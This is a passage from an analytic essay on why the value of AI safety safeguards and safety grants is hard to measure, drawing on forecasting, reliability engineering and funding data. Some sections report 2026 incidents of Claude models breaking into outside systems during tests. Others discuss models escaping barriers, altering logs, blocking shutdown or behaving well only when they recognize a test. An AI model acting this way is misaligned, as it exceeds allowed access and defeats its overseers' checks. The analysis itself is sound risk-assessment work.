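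A funder can't use the study to work out what any particular safeguard is worth. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations briefly to avoid anchoring the experts on particular numbers, and they acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different policies. The scenario also doesn't include a cost, so nobody can use it to calculate risk reduction per dollar.

The similarity of the answers is another reason for caution. Average severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale for all 24 risks, although they ranged from misinformation to environmental damage. Experts may have lowered each answer by a similar amount because the second scenario mentioned mitigation, without working out what mitigation would do. Catastrophic probability fell more for risks that started higher. Saeri and colleagues say this could mean that those risks are easier to reduce, that work on them is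 already under way, or that their probabilities had more room to fall.

### How accurate the forecasts are

The Active Site trial was a rare chance to check some of these forecasters. Before the results came out, the median respondent to the survey by Parry and colleagues expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the language-model group to complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8 and 16 percent. Virologists knew the most about the work but did worst, predicting 30 and 40 percent.

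Forecasters were clearly wrong about how hard the tasks were for novices, but it is less certain that they were wrong about the relative benefit of AI. The forecast success rate of 27 percent with language models is far outside the range consistent with the trial's results. However, the median forecasts imply that the models would multiply the success rate by 2.25, and the trial's confidence interval for that ratio extends to 2.62.

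The experts and superforecasters in the earlier study made a different mistake. Most of them thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on the written test until after 2030. By April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, had tested o3 and found that it already matched such a team.

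Forecasters therefore underestimated how quickly AI would pass the test and, in the later survey, overestimated how many novices would succeed with its help. These errors could partly cancel out in a forecast of overall risk, but not in an estimate of how much risk follows from a given test score, because that estimate depends only on the link between the score and real-world harm.

Later events also allow a rough check on the 1.5 percent forecast. If experts had meant it literally, their estimates of annual risk should have risen to about 1.5 percent once AI passed the virology test. But Parry and colleagues ran their survey after the test result was public, and the median forecast was still 0.3 percent. The two surveys differed in both respondents and question wording, so this comparison can't show that anyone was inconsistent. TIME reported that the institute planned to survey the original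 experts again, which would be a much better check.

Parry and colleagues did survey 65 of their 77 respondents again three months later, when the respondents knew the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, a small change given how badly most of them had misjudged the trial. Some may have thought that a trial of mid-2025 models provided little evidence about 2028.

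Respondents also agreed more closely in the second survey. In the first, the middle half of forecasts ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent, so the most risk a safeguard could remove differed by a factor of 200 across that range. But respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's result before the second survey, so some may have moved towards the group without learning anything new about epidemics.

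The outbreak forecasts are almost impossible to score. Suppose one person puts the annual risk at 0.3 percent and another at 0.7 percent. A year without an outbreak favours the first forecaster by 0.997 to 0.993, which is hardly any evidence. Even a century without one would favour the first by only about 1.5 to 1, and it would take more than 570 outbreak-free years to reach 10 to 1. A single outbreak would favour the second by about 2.3 to 1. Yet a safeguard that eliminated the risk would be worth more than twice as much if the second forecaster were right.

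People who forecast such events also get little chance to improve. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* notes that overconfidence depends on how often people get feedback on their predictions, and that weather forecasters, who get it constantly, are particularly well calibrated. Skill at forecasting common events may carry over to rare ones, but that is hard to confirm. The 15 people who predicted the Active Site trial most accurately gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for the whole group. This is only weak evidence that the lower figure is more accurate.

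A funder can get more useful feedback by asking for forecasts of events that will happen soon, such as the results of the next laboratory trial or the date when a new jailbreak defeats a safeguard. After learning the 2025 result, respondents predicted that 7 percent of novices with language models would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent if it did so in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6 to 7.5 percent. That range is only 1.5 percentage points wide, and one more success or failure in a group of 77 would move the result by about 1.3 points.

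## Why comparison fails for rare catastrophes

Analysts fall back on forecasts because a direct comparison would take far more history than anyone has. Suppose the annual risk of a catastrophe is 0.3 percent, the figure that the median biosecurity expert gave for a large epidemic, and a safeguard halves it. To detect this by experiment, a researcher would need two groups, one with the safeguard and one without, each of size

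n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the annual risks without and with the safeguard. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the researcher an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. With p₁ = 0.003 and p₂ = 0.0015,

n = 7.85 × 0.00449 ÷ 0.00000225 ≈ 15,700

Each observation is one world watched for one year, so the experiment requires about 15,700 world-years with the safeguard and as many without it. The researcher would expect 47 catastrophes in the unprotected group and 24 in the protected one. The advertisers Lewis and Rao studied also needed enormous samples, but they could observe millions of shoppers.

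A comparison's ability to detect a change in risk depends more on the number of events than on the number of years. Detecting a halving of the event rate takes about 70 events across the two groups, however rare the event is. If attackers get past a classifier every day, a company can measure an improvement within months.

### What a clean record shows

Surgeons face a milder version of this problem when an operation has never gone wrong. If each of n operations carries the same risk p, the chance that all of them go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent once p exceeds about 3/n. A surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations can therefore be 95 percent confident that the death rate is below 1 percent, but can't conclude that it is zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, offered this "rule of three" as a reminder to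 surgeons who reported no complications. The rule works for samples larger than about 30.

By the same rule, it would take 1,000 years without a catastrophe to show that the annual risk is below 0.3 percent. People have used AI chatbots widely for about four years, which is too short a period for the rule of three. Under the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/4), four years without an AI-enabled epidemic rule out only an annual risk above 53 percent.

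Such bounds are also a poor way to compare safeguards. Suppose one safeguard passes 300 tests without a failure and another passes 3,000. The rule gives upper bounds of 1 percent and 0.1 percent on their failure rates, so the second looks ten times as safe, although the only known difference is the number of tests. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that comparisons based on the rule can be incoherent, and that the pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several bounds. For example, if neither of two kinds of failure occurs in the same 3,000 tests, adding their separate bounds gives 0.2 percent, but applying the rule to both kinds together gives 0.1 percent.

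A Bayesian analyst starts instead with a prior, a probability distribution describing their beliefs before seeing the record. When the record contains no events, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. After four clean years, a prior that treats every annual risk from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible gives an estimate of 17 percent. The Jeffreys prior, which statisticians also use to represent ignorance, gives 10 percent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends putting all the available information into the prior, and warns that deliberately cautious figures can backfire in later decisions. A company that assumed a 17 percent annual risk would conclude that a safeguard that halves the risk removes more than 8 percentage points a year. If the true risk were 0.3 percent, the safeguard would remove 0.15 points.

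### The limits of testing software

Aircraft engineers have needed software with at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated that at that failure rate, someone testing a single copy would expect to wait about 1.14 million years (10 billion hours) for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

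Engineers had hoped to avoid this by having separate teams write versions of the same program, then letting the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that the true rate might be once in 10 million hours, a thousand times worse, and that a century of testing would probably not reveal the difference. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. An AI company that multiplies the failure rates of its safeguards to claim a tiny overall rate is also assuming that the safeguards fail independently.

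Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who begins with no idea how reliable a system is and then watches it run for time t₀ without a failure. The chance that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has a 50 percent chance of lasting another year and a 9 percent chance of lasting another ten. To conclude after only 1,000 hours of testing that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours, an observer essentially has to believe it before the test starts.

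Systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli estimate that testing would take 1.32 years for a system with the one-in-a-billion requirement that gets one input a day and takes a tenth of a second per test. Language models are closer to this case than flight software is, because a developer can run many separate queries at once. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini noted that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, which shifted the doubt to whether the tests were trustworthy. For a language model, that depends on whether the test queries resemble real ones and whether the grader recognizes a harmful answer.

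### Forecasting rare outputs

Developers can sometimes estimate the risk of a harmful answer that never appeared in their tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this with the "Gumbel-tail method". It comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of measurements. The method has four steps:

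1. For each test query, measure p, the probability that the model gives a specified harmful answer. A developer can often calculate p directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word.
2. Convert p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. To forecast the most dangerous of n queries, set S to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert this score back into a probability.

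Suppose the worst query in 100 gets the harmful answer one time in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 gets it one time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). A straight line on these scales means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two thirds. The worst query in 10,000 should then get the harmful answer about 0.2 percent of the time (10^−2.67), and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7 percent of the time (10^−1.78).

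Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 chemical and biological topics. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across their wider tests of the worst query, 72 percent of forecasts were that close. The average error was about fiftyfold, so some misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

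Errors this large could easily obscure the effect of a safeguard that halves the worst-query risk, unless the errors in the forecasts with and without the safeguard largely cancelled out. A ten-thousandfold reduction would be much easier to detect.

The method also assumes that real queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only for deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test, but popular models handle billions of queries a day.

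A rare type of prompt can make the forecast wrong even without an adaptive attacker. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of one prompt in 100 million that makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in real use would contain about 100. They also tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a reply began with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested.

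Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments and lowered the worst-case risk. But the training needs a constraint, because a model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one unconstrained run, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest chance of leaking a secret password rose from about 11 percent to more than 50 percent.

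Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, matched brute-force estimates of the probability of a harmful answer to each query with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They created a deliberately unsafe version of a model, collected its answers, and gave less weight to those that the original model would rarely produce. Suppose 50 of 500 answers are harmful, and the unsafe version was 1,000 times as likely as the original to give each of them. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 50/500 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000.

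It also showed that innocent rephrasing could change the rate by several orders of magnitude. Asking only once can be misleading too. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of test queries when each was asked once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them when each was asked 10,000 times. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses even rarer outputs, with probabilities down to about one in a billion. All these methods estimate how often a model produces an output, which is only one input to a risk model.

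### Precursors

Analysts can also count precursors, lesser events that share part of the causal path to a catastrophe. The NRC has run a programme for this since 1979. When something goes wrong at a reactor, its analysts enter the event into a model of the plant and calculate the conditional probability that it would have led to core damage, given what was still working. An event counts as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million. A simple estimate of the accident rate is then

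rate = sum of the conditional probabilities ÷ reactor-years of operation

If 2,000 reactor-years produced 40 precursors, each with an average chance of one in 10,000 of leading to an accident, the estimated rate would be two accidents per million reactor-years. Aviation regulators also study near misses, such as two aircraft passing too close together, and they know how many flights took place.

Precursors can be useful even when no accident rate can be estimated from them. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation shut off emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power and suffered no serious damage. Eighteen months later, a similar sequence of events caused the accident at Three Mile Island.

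The 2026 incidents in which Claude models acted on real outside systems during tests look like precursors to a loss of control. To estimate how often such incidents happen, an analyst has to divide the number of incidents by the number of opportunities for them, but the published figures produce very different rates.

| Incidents | Possible denominator | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 break-ins found in Anthropic's first search | About 141,000 test transcripts | 1 in 47,000 |
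| 4 break-ins known after a wider scan | About 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |
| 9 runs with harmful outside actions in AISI's test | 43 runs | 1 in 5 |

The highest rate is about 25 million times the lowest. An opportunity is an occasion when a model able to break into a system had both a route to it and a task that might lead it to try. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably contain no such opportunity. All 43 of AISI's runs arguably do, but they come from a single test in which the model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off.

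Drug regulators face a similar problem when doctors and patients report side effects voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using such reports to estimate how common a side effect is. A low count may also reflect a weak search. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. Anthropic's first search missed a case, so a company that reports no incidents should also report how many known incidents its search can find.

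An analyst would also need the probability that such an incident would lead to a catastrophe. The NRC can calculate this from a detailed model of each plant, but there is no accepted equivalent for loss of control. If the probability were between one in a million and one in 100, the four break-ins would represent 0.000004 to 0.04 expected catastrophes.

Precursors are more useful in a sealed test, where the tester knows how many opportunities the model had. If a model takes harmful outside actions in 21 percent of runs, as in AISI's test, about 185 runs with a safeguard and 185 without it would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving of that rate. Such a drop would show that the safeguard also reduces catastrophes only if the safeguard blocks a step that leads to both the harmful actions and catastrophes. Conversely, an alarm that lets staff stop a model after it breaks in would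 not reduce the number of break-ins, but it might prevent a catastrophe.

### One world and its survivors

More data would not solve every problem with comparison. There is no second world to use as a control, and comparing different years in this one is also difficult. What people learn from safety research carries over into later years, so an analyst cannot remove it to create an untreated year. The first catastrophe might also prevent any further observations.

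A catastrophe might also leave nobody to record the result. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would have wiped out all observers, because nobody can find one in their own past. Suppose 1,000 worlds face a 1 percent annual risk of extinction and another 1,000 face a 0.1 percent risk. After a century, about 366 of the more dangerous worlds and 905 of the safer ones survive, and the people in all of them see no extinction in their past.

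In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas argues against treating this as a bias. Much depends on whether people may count their own survival as evidence. If they may, a century without a catastrophe favours the safer kind of world by 905 to 366, or about 2.5 to 1, as in an ordinary calculation. If they have to take their survival for granted, they learn nothing from that century about which kind of world they live in.

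The dispute over whether survival counts as evidence has little practical effect on estimates of AI risk so far. Even if survival does count, four years without a catastrophe would favour the safer world by only about 1.04 to 1. The dispute also does not arise for catastrophes with many survivors, such as an epidemic that kills 100,000 people.

### When the risk model is wrong

A risk model can give a very low probability because the risk is low or because the model contains a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that the chance of a mistake can matter more than the probability the model produces. The overall probability of a catastrophe is

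P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if the model is right) × P(model is right) + P(catastrophe if the model is wrong) × P(model is wrong)

Ord and colleagues applied this reasoning to fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. They concluded that the risk was larger than the official estimates.

Suppose an AI company uses a model to estimate that a safeguard lowers the annual risk of a catastrophe from one in 10,000 to one in a million. Suppose also that there is a 1 percent chance the model is wrong, in which case the risk is 1 percent with or without the safeguard. The overall risk then falls only from 0.0199 to 0.0101 percent. The company would report a 99 percent reduction, although the true figure is 49 percent.

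The absolute reduction hardly changes, from 0.0099 percentage points according to the model to 0.0098 after allowing for the mistake. Model error can therefore badly distort an estimate of how safe a system is while distorting an estimate of what one safeguard adds much less, as long as the safeguard's effect doesn't depend heavily on the part that is wrong. The possibility of model error also changes what the company should do next. Further safeguards of the same kind could remove at most another 0.0001 points, whereas a review that caught half of the possible mistakes in time to fix them would remove about 0.005.

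Leaving out a kind of catastrophe that nobody has imagined is an especially hard mistake to correct. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose in *Dark Speculation* that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. US insurers already do part of this for terrorism. For example, the government has asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive material from a specific street corner in Atlanta.

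To value a safeguard, underwriters could price each AI scenario twice, once with the safeguard and once without it. The prices would still be judgements, but the underwriters would at least have to explain how the safeguard changes events. This method would not cover scenarios that no one involved had thought of.

### Heavy tails

Expected loss can be unstable even when analysts agree about how often incidents happen. In some fields, a few extreme events cause most of the damage. These losses have a heavy tail, which means that their probability falls slowly as their size increases.

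In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman argued that limited data on how much the planet could warm gives the probability distribution for warming a heavy tail. If the harm to human welfare also grows without limit as people's consumption falls toward zero, the expected harm can be infinite. Society should then be willing to give up almost everything to reduce the risk slightly, and any finite answer depends on where the analyst cuts off the tail.

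William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that this result holds only in the special case where the tail is heavy enough and people place an unlimited value on avoiding the worst outcomes. People don't behave that way towards other small risks of catastrophe, such as asteroid impacts. A limit on the possible loss makes the expected value finite.

The choice of limit can still determine the answer. Suppose the chance that an AI incident does more than x million dollars of damage is 1/√x, for any x above 1. For each limit, the table shows the average damage per incident and the value of a safeguard that prevents one incident in ten regardless of size.

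| Largest possible loss | Average damage per incident | Value of the safeguard per incident |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $62 million | $6 million |
| $1 trillion | $2 billion | $200 million |
| $100 trillion | $20 billion | $2 billion |

The limit matters a great deal when ranking a safeguard that stops common frauds against one that stops rare disasters, but less when each safeguard prevents the same share of small and large incidents. With a limit of $1 trillion, about 3 percent of incidents do more than $1 billion of damage, but they account for about 98 percent of the expected loss. A company that chose the safeguard that prevented the most incidents could easily fail to prevent nearly all of the expected loss.

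### Interference between companies

One company's safety investment can also change the harm that other companies' models cause, which biases any comparison that uses those companies as a control group. The table gives three examples. In each, two companies start with 100 units of harm a month. Company A installs a safeguard that cuts its harm per user by 40 percent, and an analyst estimates the effect by subtracting A's harm from its rival's.

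| What else happens | A's harm | Rival's harm | Apparent reduction | True change in total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival copies part of the safeguard | 60 | 80 | 20 | 60 fewer |
| Attackers move to the rival | 60 | 130 | 70 | 10 fewer |
| A doubles its users, and the rival rushes out a riskier model | 120 | 140 | 20 | 60 more |

A safeguard looks most effective in the comparison when it mostly moves harm elsewhere. The comparison gives the same result whether the safeguard prevents 60 units of harm or leads to 60 more. Advertisers can reduce this kind of interference by randomizing whole regions, since people in one city rarely change what happens in another. The leading AI companies compete in the same world market, hire from the same pool of researchers and read one another's papers, so they may in effect form a single region, with no separate one to compare it with.

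Safety work can also speed up the development of more capable AI. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make AI pursue what people want, but it also made chatbots much more useful and easier to sell.

Suppose the next generation of models will raise the annual risk of catastrophe from 0.3 to 0.6 percent, and a safety technique makes those models arrive three months earlier. The earlier arrival adds 0.075 percentage points of risk. If the technique also halves the risk from a pathway that contributes a tenth of the original 0.3 percent, it removes 0.015 points a year and takes five years to offset the added risk. A laboratory test of the technique would measure the reduction in risk from that pathway but miss the risk added by the earlier arrival.

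### Evidence that goes out of date

Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as testing revealed it. By the 40th failure, after 6,380 units of testing time, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. By the 130th, after 74,364 units, it had risen only to 1,054. Testing time had grown nearly twelvefold but the estimate less than fourfold, because the faults that caused failures most often had shown up first.

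Rare faults can make up a large share of the faults that remain in a system. In one set of large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A million copies of an AI model running at the same time would reach a combined 5,000 years in less than two days.

Each repair can also introduce a new fault, so evidence from before the repair doesn't fully apply afterward. AI companies change far more between models than a single repair would, and Anthropic released four Mythos models in 2026. If a model has run for six months without a serious failure, an observer with no other information could give it only even odds of another six without one. If the company then replaces it, the new model starts with an even shorter record, and users may give it more dangerous work because the old one seemed safe.

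### Testing the parts

Nuclear engineers and aircraft makers also face accidents too rare to count, and their method gives good reason to doubt much of this pessimism. They measure how often the parts fail and combine the results in a model of the whole system. Suppose a reactor loses outside power once in 20 years, and each of its two emergency generators fails to start one time in 50. If the failures are independent, the plant will lose all power about once in 50,000 years (20 × 50 × 50). Engineers can estimate this rate without waiting for the accident because they can test generators thousands of times.

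Even for generators, the answer depends on how often a single cause disables both. If a tenth of each generator's failures come from such a cause, such as bad fuel, the plant will lose all power about once in 8,600 years. Nuclear engineers can estimate that share from decades of records at many similar plants, but they can still miss a shared cause that isn't in those records. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded most of the plant's emergency generators at once.

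The approach works for parts of an AI system that testers can run many times under realistic conditions. A company can measure how often a shutdown command stops every copy of a model, or how often its logging system loses records. It can also test a network barrier against every known way around it.

Multiplying failure rates doesn't work against adversaries, because they choose which attacks to use. Studying a generator's weaknesses doesn't make it fail more often, unless someone uses that knowledge for sabotage. Two independent classifiers that each miss 1 percent of a fixed set of attacks will both miss one attack in 10,000. But an attacker can search for a request that gets past both and then reuse it, and the classifiers may miss that request nearly every time. The company can instead measure how long its safeguards delay attackers, as Clymer and colleagues do, but it has to update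 that figure whenever attackers get better tools.

A capable model can itself cause several safeguards to fail at once. The hacking skill that lets it through a network barrier might also let it alter the logs and block the shutdown command. If it behaves well only when it recognizes a test, test results could be wrong for every safeguard that depends on its cooperation.

A new system's risk is also hard to judge from its predecessor's record. Littlewood and Strigini explain that engineers gain confidence by making small changes to trusted designs and by building parts to withstand more stress than they will meet in use. Software has no reliable equivalent of that extra strength, because a tiny change in the input can produce a completely different result. Small changes to a trusted design can also be dangerous. Boeing based the 737 MAX on an aircraft with decades of service, but new flight-control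 software that relied on a single sensor contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. A new AI model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, and these can create paths to harm that the old risk model doesn't include.

Testing one part can still be useful when nobody can measure the others. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to try to escape and a barrier to fail. If testers get through the barrier in one attempt out of 1,000, the chance of an escape by that path is at most 0.1 percent per opportunity, even if the model always tries. This limit holds only if the testers attack the barrier at least as well as the model would.

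## Estimating what a grant changed

Engineers can test a barrier directly, but a charitable funder often pays for much earlier work, such as a small team's research that might lead to a better barrier. To estimate how much risk the grant removes, the funder has to judge whether the research will succeed, whether anyone will use it, and what would have happened without the money.

Funding for AI safety is growing quickly. According to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest charitable funder of AI safety, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Its public grant listings for two relevant funds show a higher total for 2025, about $400 million,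 probably because they cover a slightly wider range of work. It gave more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

Other funders are much smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives a total of $34.33 million for that year's round, most of it for reducing risks from AI. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed over $50 million in 2025, according to its *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. That total includes money for work on nuclear weapons and other risks.

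These figures measure cost. Coefficient Giving calls its own totals a proxy for how many promising opportunities it is finding, and says moving money is not its ultimate goal.

### From money to risk

For a grant to reduce risk, the money has to produce an output, such as a test or a paper. Somebody with influence over AI systems then has to adopt that output, and adopting it has to make harm less likely.

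Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes most of such a chain. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, built a test which showed that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, even though it refused direct requests to do so. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. How much violence this prevented is unknown. Google's change also did not result from Founders Pledge's $500,000 grant, which pays for later tests that FAR.AI is developing for the European Union's AI Office.

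Suppose a donor is considering a $200,000 grant to a project with a 5 percent chance of producing a safeguard that companies adopt. If they adopt it, the safeguard removes 0.1 percentage points of catastrophic risk. The gross effect is 0.005 points, or 5 in 100,000. That is 0.025 points per million dollars, the same as the $4 million classifier that removes 0.1 points.

The donor then has to subtract what would have happened anyway. There is a 60 percent chance that another funder would have paid for the project. If no other funder had, other researchers would still have produced 80 percent of the benefit.

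| Step | Calculation | Expected reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gross effect | 5% × 0.1 points | 50 in a million |
| Count only cases where no other funder would have paid | × 40% | 20 in a million |
| Count only the benefit that others would not have produced | × 20% | 4 in a million |

The grant's effect is 8 percent of the gross figure, or 0.002 points per million dollars. A donor who used the gross figure to compare the grant with the classifier would have rated them equally good.

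The last figure may still be too high, because it assumes the project is equally promising whether or not another funder would have paid. Funders tend to turn down weaker projects. If the chance of success is 6 percent when another funder would have paid and 3.5 percent when none would, the average is still 5 percent, but the grant's effect falls to about 3 in a million. The figure can also be too low if the donor knows something good about the project that other funders don't.

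### What the displaced funder does instead

The calculation above leaves out a benefit. If another funder would have paid, the donor's grant frees that funder's money for something else. With this benefit included, the net effect is

(1 − d) × B + d × V

where d is the chance that another funder would have paid, B is what the project adds if nobody else would have paid for it, and V is what the other funder's money achieves in its next-best use. In the example, d is 60 percent and B is 10 in a million (20 percent of 50).

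| What the freed money achieves (V) | Net effect of the grant |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 in a million |
| 5 in a million | 7 in a million |
| 10 in a million | 10 in a million |

In the last row, displacement doesn't reduce the good a donation does, because the freed money does as much good as the project. Displacement therefore reduces a donor's impact only to the extent that the other funder's next grant is worse than the project. Manifund, a platform that gives individual experts budgets to grant at their discretion, said in 2025 that its donors were not excited to "funge" against Open Philanthropy's money, meaning to pay for things that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have funded. This makes sense for donors who think they can find better projects than Open Philanthropy would fund next.

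The freed money may also go unspent for a while. A 2026 recruitment post by a Coefficient Giving grantmaker, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, says that when the organization hires one fewer grantmaker, the millions that person would have granted usually stay in an account for another year. In that case, V is the value of a later grant, which could be much lower if the most dangerous AI systems arrive soon.

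One commenter asked why organizations that Coefficient Giving likes still have funding gaps. The reasons given in reply point to different values of d:

- The organization could use more money productively, but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's bar. Another donor's money then displaces little, but it goes to something that an informed funder considers a worse use.
- The organization is waiting for Coefficient Giving to review it. The donor may only be paying for work to start sooner.
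- The organization wants a wider mix of funders. The donor's money may displace Coefficient Giving's and mainly buy independence.

Matching offers make it easy to count the same money twice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund pledges to match outside donations to some applicants, and its selection process gives those applicants a boost for the outside money they must raise to claim the pledge. If the fund matches a $100,000 donation, and the fund and the donor each take credit for what the whole $200,000 achieves, their claims add up to twice the real effect. With Shapley values, the two claims would add up to the real effect, but neither side would learn what its own money changed, which depends partly on whether the donor would have given $100,000 without the match.

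### Three substitutes for risk

Because the last link in the chain is so hard to estimate, some evaluators have counted something earlier in it.

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, used the quality-adjusted research year to compare programmes that bring people into the field. It weighted each year of research by the type of researcher, their ability and the relevance of their topic, then estimated the number of weighted years with and without each programme. It also treated research as 20 percent less valuable for each year of delay, so a year of research done eight years later counted about a sixth as much.

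Quality-adjusted research years at least include a counterfactual, but it was an estimate. One social event at a machine-learning conference supposedly produced 150 of these years for $5,200, or about $35 each. Such a low price may reflect the assumptions more than the event. The unit also gives no value to work by politicians or lobbyists.

In 2025, Abramovitch and Chen, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed another unit for comparing video channels:

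quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the quality of the audience, with the average person set at 1. Qf is how well the video conveys an important message, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, a well-known AI safety presenter. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants viewers to hear. Good channels produced about 150 to 300 viewer minutes per dollar, adjusted for these three factors. Advertising existing videos would produce about eight unadjusted viewer minutes per dollar.

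Michaël Trazzi, who runs one of the channels, objected that the figures for his short videos were badly wrong. His corrections for viewing time and cost raised his score from 18 to 389 per dollar. Abramovitch rejected the cost correction because Trazzi had counted only four weeks of paid work, at $2,000 a week, and left out nine weeks of unpaid work. But if Trazzi's viewing figures are right, counting all 13 weeks at that rate still gives a score of about 120, more than six times the original. Trazzi also thought the quality weights were unreasonable because they rated his long videos 60 times lower than Miles's, even though one of his most popular was an interview with Miles.

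Even with better data, an estimate can measure the wrong thing. Trazzi later argued that viewing time is the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. A video with about 80,000 views led people to send more than 2,000 emails to their political representatives, while one with 1.4 million views apparently led to far fewer. Abramovitch and Chen also acknowledge that they measured average rather than marginal cost-effectiveness.

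The third unit comes from a 2020 Open Philanthropy survey of 217 people who were doing, or interested in, work to improve the long-term future. Respondents rated how 34 organizations, writings and discussion groups had affected their positive impact on the world. An influence received one point if it had slightly helped, three if it had helped and ten if it had helped a lot, and lost the same number for the corresponding kinds of hindrance. Open Philanthropy also gave more weight to people whose careers it considered more valuable.

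This method resembles multi-touch attribution in advertising. Open Philanthropy chose the respondents because it expected them to have a large positive impact, much as attribution systems start with people who bought something. The survey left out people who read the same books or attended the same events and then did something else. Respondents also had to judge what had changed their lives, and the points were not reduced to account for other influences that could have had the same effect.

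In its survey, Open Philanthropy ranked first or second among the influences when respondents chose from its list, but 13th or 15th when they answered without prompting. It warned that its ranking "should perhaps be mostly ignored", because respondents might have been crediting it for other organizations it funded, and because it could see who gave each answer.

| Unit | What it counts | Estimates what would have happened anyway? | Main gap |
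|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-adjusted research year | Research time, weighted by person and topic | Yes | Whether anyone uses the research |
| Quality-adjusted viewer minute | Viewing time, weighted by audience and message | No | What viewers do afterwards |
| Impact point | How much people say an influence helped them | No | People who met the same influence but did other work |

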